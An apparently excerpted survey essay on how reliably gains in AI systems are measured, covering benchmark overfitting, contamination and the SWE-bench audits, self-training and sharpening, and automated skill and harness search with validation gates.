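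Kaggle competitions allow a comparison that avoids the problem of harder images, because the host scores every submission on two parts of one test set. Participants see the public score during the contest and the private score only at the end. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* and found little sign of overfitting. Even among the top submissions, the effect was typically below one percentage point. The exceptions were mostly competitions with a very small test set or one that the host had not split at random.

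Other accounts of Kaggle are less reassuring. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) describes public leaderboards as easy to overfit, and *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that a team in the Higgs boson competition fell from first place to eighth after tuning its settings semi-automatically to the public score. These accounts are compatible with the meta-analysis, because a small gap in score can move a team down several places when the leaders are close together, and *Kaggle Chronicles* illustrates its point partly with the competitions where the gap was widest.

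Blum and Hardt offer an explanation for the mild results. Analysts who use the test only to check whether a new version scores well above their previous best are in effect running the Ladder by hand. Correlated scores also limit the inflation, as the example of the twenty versions showed, and so do large test sets.

### Whether automated loops are different

An automated loop can query its validation set day and night, but the number of queries alone does not make the Kaggle finding inapplicable. One speech-recognition contest in the meta-analysis had 24,263 submissions and only 3,171 public test examples, yet showed no serious overfitting.

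Small validation sets are a better reason for concern. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting. Validation sets for agents often have a few dozen or a few hundred tasks, because each attempt is slow and expensive.

The kind of feedback also matters. A Kaggle participant receives a number, while an automated editor often reads the whole record of a failed attempt and may write what it finds there into the next version. By Dwork and colleagues' reasoning, ten yes-or-no answers can lead a developer to at most 1,024 different next versions, which is few enough for a statistician to correct for. The record of one failed attempt contains thousands of bits of information, which allows too many possible versions for that correction to be useful.

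*Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2026) reports a test of GEPA, a program that rewrites an agent's prompt after studying its attempts. The agent's success rate on the tasks GEPA had worked with rose from 62.5 to 70.8 per cent. On those tasks and a set of new ones together, the agent with the new prompt solved 54.5 per cent and the original 56.8. The prompt had grown from 5 lines to 103, much of it lessons about particular tasks. The evidence is thin, because each agent had only two attempts per task, the shortfall is probably a run or two, and the comparison favours a product of the researchers' own company. Still, it is hard to explain lessons about named tasks as anything but fitting to the test.

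The reassuring results therefore probably extend to loops that receive only a score on thousands of tasks, but they give little reason to trust a loop that receives transcripts from fifty tasks.

### Test problems in the training data

Contamination means that a model's training data contained the test problems or their answers. It can happen without any developer looking at a score, because benchmark questions circulate on the web and developers train models on web text.

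Contamination can inflate a gain if the self-training loop makes recall more reliable, even though the model has memorized the same answers before and after the loop. Suppose a model reproduces a memorized answer in 40 per cent of its attempts and otherwise gives scattered wrong ones. A majority vote will pick the memorized answer, and training on the vote may raise its share to 95 per cent. The benchmark then shows a large gain, none of which helps with a problem that was never on the web. In 2025 researchers reported a similar pattern in Qwen models, where some gains from reinforcement learning appeared on older mathematics sets but not on newly made problems.

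Contamination can also grow between versions if the new version starts from a model with more recent training data. Programming benchmarks are especially exposed because their answers are public code.

### The audits of SWE-bench

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks drawn from open-source projects. The model receives a description of a fault and must change the code so that a set of hidden tests passes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that an earlier OpenAI model, o3, had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. The most common flaw was tests that checked for details missing from the description. In one task, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", so a correct repair that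 uses another name fails.

Such tests favour models that remember details of the software. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning mentioned a parameter that it linked to a later release. The task description did not ask for that parameter but the hidden tests required it, so a model that did not know about it could fix the fault properly and still fail. The 82 flawed tasks are about 16 per cent of the benchmark, so a model that fails all of them can score at most about 84 per cent. The best published score at the time was 80.9 per cent, which left little room to improve without passing flawed tasks.

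OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2 reproduced the essential lines of one official repair from a fragment of the task description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a task from little more than its identification number. This is good evidence that developers trained all three models on some of the tasks. OpenAI does not say how many tasks were involved or how many points this added to the models' scores, so the published evidence does not fully support its claim that further gains no longer reflect meaningful improvement.

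OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where the same questioning found fewer and milder cases. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later withdrew that advice because of faulty tasks. The best models' scores on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 of those tasks broken, and a separate review by engineers found 249. The audit makes no new claim about contamination.

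Even on the lower count of broken tasks, only 73 per cent of the tasks are sound, so a model that scores 80.3 must be passing some of the broken ones. It could do so by guessing a required name, by relying on memory, or because the tests are too weak to catch an incomplete repair. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark. Broken tasks can make a gain look smaller or larger than it is. A task that no version can pass hides real improvement, while a weak test can count a half-finished repair as a new success.

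### What fresh, dated and private tests repair

Fresh tasks remove the effects of both lucky selection and adaptive reuse, but only until someone acts on the result. If the developer sees a disappointing score, changes the system and tests it again on the same tasks, those tasks have become validation tasks.

A new test set is rarely exactly as hard as the old one, as was the case with the new ImageNet images, so both the old and new versions of the model have to be tested on it. The set must also be large enough to detect the gain. With 200 tasks and a correlation of 0.7 between the two versions' scores, the standard error of the gain is 2.7 points, so the test could easily miss a true gain of three points. Reducing the standard error to 1.5 points takes about 640 tasks.

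A dated test uses only problems published after the developer finished collecting the model's training data. This keeps copies of the test problems out of that data, but some of the problems may be old ones reworded. The protection is also temporary, because the next model may train on text that includes the test problems.

Private tests last longer because the questions never reach the web, but each reported score still reveals a little about them. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) recounts that the organizers of the ARC Prize, a contest in abstract puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores against the same 100 private tasks by 2024 and acknowledged the risk of overfitting. Private tests are also harder to audit. Outsiders could find the broken tests in SWE-bench because its tasks were public, whereas users of a private benchmark have to trust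 that its owner has checked for such errors.

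## How far gains from a model's own training signal generalize

A gain from self-training can persist when measured again and on new questions from the same source, yet shrink or vanish on harder or different questions. How far it generalizes depends partly on what scored the answers during training. In many self-training loops, the model scores its own answers, and nothing outside the model corrects its scoring errors. The concepts of sharpening and the generation-verification gap describe what such a loop can achieve.

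### Sharpening and the generation-verification gap

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) defines sharpening as any process that shifts a model's probability towards answers with a higher self-reward. Self-reward is a measure of the model's confidence in an answer, such as the probability it assigns to the whole text. Choosing the most probable token at every step is a rough way to sharpen a model while it is in use. Finding the whole answer with the highest self-reward takes far more computation because there are so many possible answers. Self-training does this computation in advance, so that a single sample from the trained model is more likely to be an answer with a high self-reward under the original model.

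A model can be certain of a wrong answer, so the paper uses a separate term, the sharpening mechanism, for the case where the answers a model is most certain of also do best on the task. This can be true of one set of questions and false of another. Suppose a model answers some questions correctly half the time and spreads its errors over many different answers. On other questions, it gives the right answer 30 per cent of the time and one particular wrong answer 50 per cent of the time. Complete sharpening makes the model always give its most likely answer, so it gets every question of the first kind right and every question of the second kind wrong. If two-thirds of the development questions are of the first kind, accuracy on them rises from 43 to 67 per cent. If only one-third of users' questions are of the first kind, accuracy on those falls from 37 to 33 per cent.

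A model can also judge each answer in a separate step, as when it reads a solution and looks for mistakes. This helps only if the model judges better than it generates. The generation-verification gap measures the difference, and in a simple form it is

gap = (share of accepted answers that are correct) − (share of all generated answers that are correct)

If the answers a model accepts are no more accurate than its usual output, the gap between them is zero, and training on the accepted answers teaches the model nothing about which answers are right. Qi and colleagues, who connect their results to research on this gap by Song and colleagues, gave two Gemma models 100 puzzle solutions to judge, half of them correct. Gemma 3 4B accepted 26 correct and 21 incorrect solutions, so the solutions it accepted were correct about 5 percentage points more often than the full set. Gemma 3 1B, a quarter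 of the size, accepted 16 and 15, a gap of less than 2 points. The sample is too small to show whether the two gaps differ, but the smaller model clearly rejected more correct solutions, 34 of the 50 against 24. After one round of self-training, the 4B model accepted 31 correct and 9 incorrect solutions, which widened its gap to 27.5 points. The puzzles came from the training set, however, so its judgement may have improved less on new ones.

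### Training on small puzzles and testing on large ones

Qi and colleagues used their knights and knaves puzzles, which are about truth-tellers and liars, to test how close a training loop without access to correct answers can come to oracle supervision. The training puzzles had two or three people, and the test puzzles had two to eight.

The model wrote eight solutions per puzzle and judged each one 16 times. In the standard setting, a verdict counted as clear if at least 60 per cent of the judgements agreed. The team paired solutions judged good with ones judged bad and trained the model on the pairs using direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred solution in each pair more probable relative to the other. The table gives the percentage of puzzles that Gemma 3 4B solved.

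| Training | 2–3 people | 4–5 people | 6–8 people | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 31.0 | 10.3 | 31.0 |
| Own verdicts, one round | 70.9 | 45.4 | 17.5 | 40.7 |
| Own verdicts, three rounds | 75.2 | 49.6 | 19.7 | 44.1 |
| Own verdicts, 2–3 people then 4–5 | 76.2 | 49.7 | 20.6 | 44.8 |
| True answers, one round | 78.4 | 52.6 | 21.4 | 46.6 |
| True answers, 2–3 people then 4–5 | 84.2 | 60.2 | 28.2 | 53.3 |

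The gain extended to larger puzzles. After three rounds of self-training on puzzles with two or three people, the model had gained 13 points on puzzles of that size, 19 on puzzles with four or five people and 9 on the largest. One round of training with true answers produced a similar pattern, so the smaller gain on the largest puzzles is not specific to self-training.

The two oracle results should be compared with different self-training results. One round of oracle training on the small puzzles reached 46.6 per cent, 5.9 points above the 40.7 per cent from one round of self-training. Adding a second oracle round, on puzzles with four or five people, raised the score to 53.3 per cent, which should be compared with 44.8 per cent for self-training, a gap of 8.5 points. Qi and colleagues report a gap of 8 to 13 points, but the upper figure compares one round of self-training with two rounds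 on true answers. The larger puzzles were not essential to the better oracle result, since one round on the model's own verdicts followed by one on true answers, both using only the small puzzles, reached 53.2 per cent. When the order was reversed and the second round used the larger puzzles, training on the model's own verdicts added at most 1.4 points to the 46.6 per cent, and two of the four thresholds tried for a clear verdict lowered the score.

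The third round of self-training probably added less than the table suggests. Its score of 44.1 per cent is the best from four thresholds, which average 42.4. The corresponding average for the second round is 42.2, so a developer who could not choose the threshold by test score would have had little reason to run a third round.

### Larger models, smaller models and other tasks

Self-training came closest to its oracle with Gemma 3 12B. The judge wrote a critique instead of only a verdict, and the model revised its solution for up to four rounds. When a revision turned a rejected solution into an accepted one, the two became a training pair. Accuracy rose from 47.5 to 52.8 per cent, compared with 53.6 per cent for the oracle, which used true answers. Self-training therefore achieved 5.3 points of the oracle's 6.1-point gain. But the oracle sorted solutions that had not been revised, and it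 had only one round of training. Qi and colleagues did not report an oracle with revisions or a second round of training, and a second round helped the 4B model a great deal.

Revision can also introduce errors. In a sample of 100 solutions by the 4B model, revising each solution once corrected 27 wrong ones but made 12 correct ones wrong. Training on revisions brought that model to 42.2 per cent, only slightly above the 40.7 per cent it reached when trained on verdicts alone.

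Gemma 3 1B gained almost nothing from either method, and Qi and colleagues infer that a model needs some minimum ability before self-training works. A more specific explanation is probably that the model was guessing, so it had no tendency towards correct answers for self-training to strengthen. A puzzle with n people has 2ⁿ possible answers, so blind guessing would solve about 19, 5 and 1 per cent of the puzzles in the three size groups. The model started at 20.9, 4.9 and 1.0 per cent. Training with true answers still raised its overall score from 7.8 to 12.5 per cent.

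How much self-training helps depends on more than model size. Qwen2.5-7B, from another model family, rose from 17.3 to 19.4 per cent with self-training and to 30.6 per cent with training on true answers. Self-training therefore captured about a sixth of the gain from true answers, a much lower share than for the smaller Gemma 3 4B.

The gains on ordinary benchmarks were modest. The team trained the models on 20,000 samples from OpenThoughts3, which includes proofs and scientific questions without easily checked answers.

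| Benchmark | Gemma 3 4B, before and after | Qwen2.5-7B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 89.2, 89.0 | 90.2, 90.6 |
| MATH-500 | 75.8, 77.4 | 73.5, 76.0 |
| Hardest MATH problems | 53.7, 55.1 | 49.7, 51.5 |
| Word problems with tables | 84.5, 87.4 | 91.9, 92.3 |
| Knights and knaves | 31.0, 33.2 | 18.1, 17.6 |

Doubling the training data to 40,000 samples brought little further improvement for Gemma, and its scores on the table problems and the puzzles fell slightly.

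Part of the reason may be a small generation-verification gap. When Gemma 3 4B judged solutions to a sample of mathematics questions using this experiment's prompt, about 81 per cent of the solutions it accepted were correct. The model already solves 76 per cent of MATH-500, so if the questions are comparable, filtering raises the share of correct solutions in the training data by only about five percentage points. The move from OpenThoughts3 to the benchmarks could also explain some of the weakness. Qi and colleagues can't separate the two explanations, because many of the training questions have no reference answer to check the model's verdicts against.

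### Whether training adds new ability

If training only sharpens a model, pass@1 should rise while pass@k at a large k stays about the same. Qi and colleagues observed this pattern. Their three rounds of training raised pass@1 on the puzzles by 13 points, but pass@32 only from 78.0 to 78.8 per cent. On MATH-500, pass@1 rose from 75.8 to 78.3 per cent and pass@32 from 93.8 to 94.0.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because neither test left much room for pass@32 to rise. Averaged over the seven puzzle sizes, 32 random guesses per puzzle would include the right answer about 60 per cent of the time, and pass@32 on MATH-500 was already close to the maximum. The puzzle figures do show that the model stopped improving while it could still produce many more right answers than it had learned to prefer. The plateau at 44 per cent is therefore probably due more to poor judgement of which answers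 were right than to a lack of good solutions to learn from.

Researchers disagree about whether longer reinforcement learning with known answers as the reward can do more than this. In *The Frontier Must Grow*, Schröder (2026) summarizes a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues as finding that the trained model's advantage at small k is bounded by what the original model achieves at large k, whereas distillation introduces new patterns. Liu and colleagues claim in the title of a 2025 paper, listed in Qi and colleagues' references, that prolonged reinforcement learning "expands reasoning boundaries".

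The dispute is partly about measurement, because failure in a limited number of attempts doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability, as the false expansions of the frozen Qwen model showed. It is also about how much many small steps can achieve. Suppose a solution needs two ideas, each of which the model produces once in a thousand attempts, so both appear together once in a million. Rewards on easier problems that need only the first idea could raise its frequency to one in two. The full solution would then appear once in 2,000 attempts, often enough for further training to reward it. Each step makes an existing behaviour more frequent, but together they could let the model solve a problem that it would practically never have solved before training. Experiments with three rounds or a few hundred updates can't rule this out, but they suggest that developers shouldn't expect it from a short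 loop.

### Losing variety and losing the hard problems

Repeated rounds can also raise pass@1 while other abilities decline. In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) named this self-improvement reversal. They worked with models of the time, such as Mistral-7B and LLaMA-2-7B, and sorted 50 solutions per problem by checking them against known answers. They then fine-tuned the model on correct solutions, applied DPO to pairs of correct and incorrect ones, or alternated the two methods. Benchmark scores generally rose for four or five rounds and then levelled off or fell slightly.

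To see what the Mistral model had gained, Wu and colleagues took the test problems it failed before training and solved afterward, and gave the earlier version up to 64 attempts at each. It solved nearly all of them. This fits sharpening, but the test is biased toward that result. The problems were selected using one answer from each version, so some went from failed to solved only by chance. On CommonsenseQA, one of the benchmarks, 64 guesses would also almost always include the right option.

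The loss of variety is more direct evidence. Wu and colleagues compared 50 solutions to each problem by wording, meaning and, in mathematics, the equations used. Variety fell under all three loops, among both correct and incorrect solutions. A user who asks once may not notice, but a product that samples several answers and picks the best loses some of the benefit of sampling, because nearly identical answers tend to fail together. The next training round also has fewer different solutions to choose from.

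The team also trained on GSM8K and tested on algebra from the harder MATH collection. This is an out-of-distribution test, meaning that its questions come from a different source or kind than the training questions. Accuracy fell for the loop that only fine-tuned and for the one that alternated, and rose for DPO alone. Wu and colleagues discount the rise because the relative difference between the easiest and hardest algebra problems grew:

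disparity = (accuracy on level 1 − accuracy on level 5) / accuracy on level 1

They conclude that DPO improved the easy problems at the expense of the hard ones. The disparity ratio can't establish that, because it can grow while accuracy improves on both. For example, if accuracy rose from 40 to 60 per cent on level 1 and from 10 to 12 per cent on level 5, the ratio would rise from 0.75 to 0.80.

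Guo, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing*, describe one way that self-training neglects hard problems. They studied models that answer mathematical questions about images, again training them only on their own solutions that matched known answers. With eight attempts per question, a question that the model always gets right supplies eight training examples, one that it gets right a quarter of the time supplies two, and many of the hardest supply none. The original questions were spread evenly over five levels of difficulty, but the easiest level made up 51.1 per cent of the self-generated data and the hardest was almost absent. Over five rounds, the average solution to the hardest questions shrank by 56.5 per cent, to 136 tokens, and became shorter than the solutions to easy ones.

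Guo and colleagues found that five rounds of self-training raised Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy by 19.1 points, from 23.7 to 42.8 per cent, on questions from the same collection as the training data. On two other benchmarks of visual mathematics, the gains were 5.3 and 5.0 points. They also repeated the scarcer solutions so that every question with at least one correct solution appeared equally often. This added another 2.9 points on the original collection, and 2.3 and 0.2 on the others. Rebalancing therefore helped, but the gains remained much smaller on the other two benchmarks.

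### An interpreter that supplies the answers

Schröder replaced the model's judgement with a Lua interpreter. Qwen3-4B wrote short Lua programs and predicted what each would print, and the interpreter ran them to obtain the true output. If the model got at least one of four predictions for a program wrong, the program and its true output went into a pool. Each round trained a fresh set of added weights on the whole pool, which grew from 300 to 900 to 2,100 programs. Schröder repeated the procedure in four runs with different seeds.

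On a newly drawn exam of 2,340 programs, the original model predicted 8.3 per cent of the outputs correctly. The four runs averaged 8.7 per cent after the first round, 13.8 after the second and 16.7 after the third. The total gain was 8.4 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 4.6 to 12.4.

Schröder had developed the method on an older exam of 889 programs, chosen because the original model had failed them in four attempts. The first round raised the number of correct answers on that exam from 12 to between 92 and 131, but produced no measurable gain on the fresh exam. There, the trained models correctly answered some programs that the original had missed, but failed 37 per cent of those it had answered correctly. Because the older exam consisted almost entirely of the original model's failures, it could show the gains but hardly any of the losses.

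Repeating the rounds may not have contributed to the gain either. Schröder trained a comparison group once, on 2,100 programs that the original model had written but whose outputs it had failed to predict reliably, and this group reached 14.6 per cent. Repeated rounds scored 2.1 points higher, with an interval from −0.2 to 4.6, so most of the gain came from having more programs with correct outputs.

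In an earlier stage of the project, the loop tracked its progress with questions it had generated itself. Most of the measured gain did not carry over when Schröder asked for the answers in neutral wording, because it came from adaptation to the test format. A related exploratory run shows how this can happen. The untrained model often put the correct output in a code block, where the marking program didn't look for it. If Schröder had not corrected the marking, training could have raised the score by teaching the model where to write its answer.

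### What an external verifier changes

An external verifier keeps popular wrong answers out of the training data. If it also supplies the correct answer, as the Lua interpreter does, the model can learn from problems it never solves. Supplying correct answers may help more than keeping out wrong ones. In three early experiments, Schröder used the interpreter only to judge the model's own attempts, and after three rounds the models scored 21, 4 and 12 out of 889 on the exam. Three runs that trained on the interpreter's outputs scored 67, 83 and 59. The experiments were small and differed in other ways, but they are a reason not to expect the same results from a verifier that can only accept or reject answers.

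Correct verdicts don't ensure that the training questions are worth learning from. One model in the exploratory runs trained on programs that used a seeded random number generator. Their output was the same on every run, so it passed the checks, but it depended on details of the computer's software library rather than the rules of Lua. On the skill it was practising, the model went from 0 of 4 correct answers to 4 of 4. On its other skills it fell from 35 correct answers to 20, and it gave 97 as the numerical code of the first character of every string. Schröder's loop rejected this version because it also tested the other skills. The narrowing that Wu and Guo found also happened when known answers were the filter, so better verdicts alone would not have prevented it.

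A verifier also doesn't make the test resemble the product. Schröder's models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. When the original Qwen3-4B could reason first, it scored at least 47.3 per cent on the fresh exam, nearly three times the score of the trained models without reasoning. The doubling from 8.3 to 16.7 per cent is therefore not evidence that the training would improve a product that already lets the model reason.

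The wider approach also showed no gain on more realistic work. Schröder trained a 27-billion-parameter agent on its own checked attempts at repairing software, writing firmware and designing mechanical parts. The first trained version beat the original, but the serving software had cut short some of the original's attempts. When Schröder retested the original on the same serving software as the trained versions, the advantage disappeared, and a second round of training produced no measurable gain over the original. The original already solved about nine tasks in ten, which left little room for improvement.

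## Gains found by automated search over skills, agent software and training methods

The results of an automated search are easier to inspect when it rewrites a skill or harness instead of the model's weights, because anyone can read the new instructions and see what the search took from the development tasks.

### How a repair for one task becomes a rule for all

SkillOpt, a method that rewrites skills, edits a single document of instructions after each round of practice. Piao and colleagues followed two of these edits on their benchmark RBioBench, in which an agent writes R programs to analyse clinical and biological data. In round 2, SkillOpt added general checks, such as confirming that every required file exists and has the right number of rows and columns. The success rate rose by 2.5 percentage points on the training tasks and by 10 points on the test tasks. The document also told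 the agent to create summary files when a task requires them, and in round 9 SkillOpt changed this to creating one for every task. The success rate then rose by 5 points on the training tasks but fell by 5 points on the test tasks.

A developer who saw only the training scores would have preferred the harmful edit. The editor can easily write such an edit because it works from records of tasks the agent has just failed. If the agent failed because it left out a summary file, every task the editor sees needs one, so "always create one" fits the evidence as well as "create one when required" does. But the agent also loads the skill for later tasks that need no summary file, and the failure records don't show those tasks. Piao and colleagues call this skill overfitting, which they define as a gain on the training tasks that shrinks or disappears on the test tasks.

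The two edits illustrate this mechanism but are too small a sample to measure it. Out of 40 training and 40 test tasks, the agent solved one more training task after the first edit and two fewer test tasks after the second. Each change is also measured against the previous version of the skill, which may have been worse than no skill. With SkillOpt's final skill for RBioBench, the agent solved 15 per cent of the training tasks, compared with 42.5 per cent without a skill.

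Reading an edit is a poor way to predict its effect. A language model that judged the two edits from their text alone called both harmful. Across 45 edits, its predictions correlated with the change in test score at 0.39 on spreadsheet tasks and about zero on RBioBench. It did better with finished skills, picking the higher-scoring one in 108 of 126 pairs.

### How much of a skill's gain carries over

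Piao and colleagues compared six existing methods on six benchmarks. Five evolve a skill over up to 20 rounds, and the sixth writes one skill at the start and never changes it. All six used the same model, agent and division of tasks, and the team withheld the test tasks until every method had chosen its final skill.

Of the 36 final skills, 21 improved on their training tasks. Five of those kept the whole gain on the test tasks, 13 kept part of it and three kept none. Retention, the test gain minus the training gain, ranged from +3.4 to −15.0 points. The lowest figure came from the EvoSkill method, which gained 17.5 points on the spreadsheet training tasks and 2.5 on the test tasks. Averages calculated from the published scores show that the loss varied between benchmarks.

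| Benchmark | Skills that improved in training | Average training gain | Average test gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | 6 | 13.8 | 4.6 |
| Software repair | 6 | 7.5 | 3.3 |
| Health questions | 6 | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| RBioBench, both parts | 2 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| Scientific visualization | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| All | 21 | 8.4 | 4.5 |

About half the average gain survived. Five skills kept their full gain, but four of them did so by a margin of 0.4 points or less, and the fifth had gained only one training task out of 40 and one test task out of 17. The model wrote one of the five skills once and never revised it.

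The losses are uncertain too, partly because each test set had only 17 to 40 tasks. Selecting the skills that improved in training also selects some lucky scores, as choosing the best of twenty versions does. All six spreadsheet skills lost part of their gain, but they share two baseline measurements, so a chance error in either one would affect all six.

The distance between training and test tasks does not explain the pattern. The health skills kept nearly all their gain even though the test questions came from medical specialties absent from training. Some of the spreadsheet skills overfit even though the training and test tasks involved the same kinds of operation. Perhaps the health skills transferred better because advice on searching the medical literature applies to any specialty, whereas a rule about a particular column is useful only for one workbook. One of the overfit spreadsheet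 skills did hard-code column names and an output file as though every task had them.

The team's method, Generalizable Skill Optimization, keeps only a guide to writing skills. The model uses the guide to write a new skill for each task, then discards that skill along with any column names in it. This method had the highest test score on all six benchmarks, by 4.3 to 22.5 points. But it also makes an extra model call for every task, checks its own output and may retry once, which the other methods don't do. Piao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't show which part produced the gain. On spreadsheets, the method gained 12.5 points in training and 32.5 on the test. Better generalization could explain a test gain as large as the training gain, but not one 20 points larger, so something else probably contributed. A simple first test would be to give the agent without a skill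 the same check and retry.

### Learning from failures alone

The graders in that study told each method which tasks had failed. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) withheld this information in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*. They selected tasks that a model had failed three times and let the agent write lessons from further failures into its memory, skill or harness, without giving it verdicts or correct answers. The agent retried the failed task once after each update, and the team tested it on held-out tasks at intervals.

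The agents recovered some of the failed tasks but made little progress on the held-out ones, and some got worse. Extending the practice to 800 household tasks in a simulated home did not change this. Some of the recoveries may be luck, like the frozen Qwen model's false expansions, since an agent that solves a task one time in five has a 51 per cent chance of failing it three times in a row.

Zhao and colleagues then read the lessons. Of the updates they reviewed, 25 to 53 per cent gave the wrong cause for the failure and 20 to 35 per cent dropped a condition or stated a guess as fact, depending on the model, method and environment. In one case, "go back before a new search" became "always go back from a results page", the same kind of error as the compulsory summary file.

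Wrong lessons were only part of the problem. When the team kept only the lessons they had checked by hand, the agents recovered slightly more of the original tasks, but on held-out tasks four of the five agents still did no better than with no lessons. The correct lessons were tied to particular steps in the tasks they came from.

Lessons from successful attempts transferred better than lessons from failed ones, because a success records a whole working procedure rather than at most one thing to avoid. Showing the agent the grader's verdict or letting it explore further after a failure helped little. The comparison between successes and failures is confounded by task difficulty, since the successes came from tasks the model had already solved three times, which are easier than those it had failed three times.

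In *EvoAgentBench*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined whether the training tasks contain anything worth transferring. They extracted reusable procedures from records of agents at work, had experts review the doubtful cases, and chose 528 training and 267 test tasks so that every test task shares a procedure with a training task. Supplying the curated procedures raised scores in all four domains, but no automatic method raised them in every combination of agent software and model. Because the curators also matched procedures to test tasks, which nobody would do for a deployed agent, the result suggests that useful experience was available but the automatic methods failed either to extract it or to retrieve it at the right moment.

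### Evolved harnesses

Searches over a whole harness can change tools and control code as well as instructions. *Beneath the Surface* applied four search methods to two harnesses on banking and terminal tasks, at a cost of about $720 to $2,370 per search. All sixteen evolved agents solved some tasks that they had failed before the search, but failed others that they had previously solved, and they often cost more to run.

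The headline gains in that study cover each benchmark as a whole, including the tasks used in the search. Wang and colleagues also report how much each set of tasks contributed, so the gain on each set can be calculated. For the agent whose average success on the banking tasks rose by 5.2 points, the gain was about 7 points on the training tasks, 8 on the validation tasks and slightly below zero on the test tasks. Ten of the sixteen agents improved on the test tasks. Averaged over eight agents, the banking gain was 2.6 points on the training tasks and 1.1 on the test tasks, and the gain for terminal tasks was 2.9 and 2.1 points, respectively.

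The team then tested the eight terminal agents, unchanged, on a benchmark of long programming tasks. Seven solved more tasks at least once in eight attempts, but six had a lower average success rate per attempt, so a user who asks once would have been slightly worse off with those six.

The most favourable result comes from *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026), in which a model rewrote its own harness after batches of 60 tasks, twelve from each of five benchmarks. Every batch used new tasks, so the search could not keep fitting the same ones. The model could add at most 500 lines of code in the first round and 100 in the fifth. Earlier trials without a limit had accumulated rules that applied only to individual tasks.

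On held-out tasks, the harness improved results by 5.3 points for GLM-5.3 and 5.0 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. Three separate runs with GPT-5.6 Sol ended within a point of each other. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash gained 1.9 points, which may be due to chance, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored lower than it had at the start. On five benchmarks the search had not used, GPT-5.6 Sol gained about 12.5 points on average, but most of that gain came from one benchmark and the other four barely changed.

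Xu started from a 49-line harness that had no time limits on commands and no way to shorten long output. Much of the search consisted of adding such features, which help with almost any task, so the gain is real on new tasks. But commercial harnesses already have these features, and the evolved versions that improved scored within about a point of the commercial harness for the same model. A company whose product already runs on a mature harness should therefore not expect another five points.

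### Gates that test each change before accepting it

The obvious defence against overfitting is an acceptance gate, which tests each proposed change on tasks that did not prompt it. Piao and colleagues' gate compares the old and new versions on the same validation tasks and accepts the change only if

repairs − 2 × regressions > 0

An edit that repairs five tasks and breaks two scores 1 and passes, while one that repairs four and breaks two scores 0 and fails. The rule guards against edits that help some tasks at the expense of others, but it is less effective at rejecting edits that do nothing. Suppose a useless edit produces, by chance, an average of 0.75 apparent repairs and 0.75 apparent regressions on 20 validation tasks. It would pass about 26 per cent of the time, compared with about 32 per cent if regressions were not counted double. Running each task several times would help more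 than a heavier penalty.

In *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection*, Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong (2026) present a method that starts with no added instructions and replaces its best version only when a new one scores higher on held-out validation tasks. To test this rule, they ran the same search on household tasks but selected versions by their scores on the tasks used for learning.

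| Version | Score on the tasks used to choose it | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | | 63.6 |
| Search without the gate | 100.0 | 66.7 |
| Search with the gate | | 67.3 |

The ungated agent still beat the original by 3.1 points, despite the drop from 100.0 to 66.7 that Nguyen and colleagues emphasize as evidence of severe overfitting. The gate improved the agent that users would receive by only another 0.6 points, so its main benefit here was to prevent a misleading development score.

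A gate matters more where changes do harm. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, every new version lowered the validation score, so the method kept its empty starting point. A method without a gate scored 0.136, compared with 0.429 for the original agent. The missing gate may not explain that low score, because the two methods differ in other ways and another ungated method had the best score on WebShop.

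A gate also can't make validation scores reliable estimates of performance on new tasks. On customer-service tasks, the gated search raised its validation score from 0.20 to 0.36, but the resulting agent solved 40.0 per cent of 60 test tasks, while the original agent solved 41.7 per cent. The guarantee that the final version is no worse than the original applies only to the validation tasks.

Stricter gates can also reject good candidates. In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang and colleagues replayed the decisions from their sixteen searches with a stricter gate that required a higher average and limited losses on individual tasks. The original gates had kept the best candidate in fifteen of the searches, and the stricter one kept it in six. Candidates often did poorly on a small validation set but well in the fuller evaluation.

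Gates may also affect whether gains accumulate when developers optimize an agent repeatedly. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, the study in which the GEPA prompt grew to 103 lines, ran each method on twelve tasks, tested the result on ten new ones, and then ran a second round of optimization on all 22. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages, with two attempts per task.

| Agent | Twelve old tasks | Ten new tasks | All 22, after a second round |
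|---|---|---|---|
| Original, never optimized | 15 of 24 | 10 of 20 | 25 of 44 |
| GEPA | 17 of 24 | 7 of 20 | 32 of 44 |
| Meta Harness | 16 of 24 | 14 of 20 | 26 of 44 |
| RELAI-VCL | 19 of 24 | 13 of 20 | 34 of 44 |

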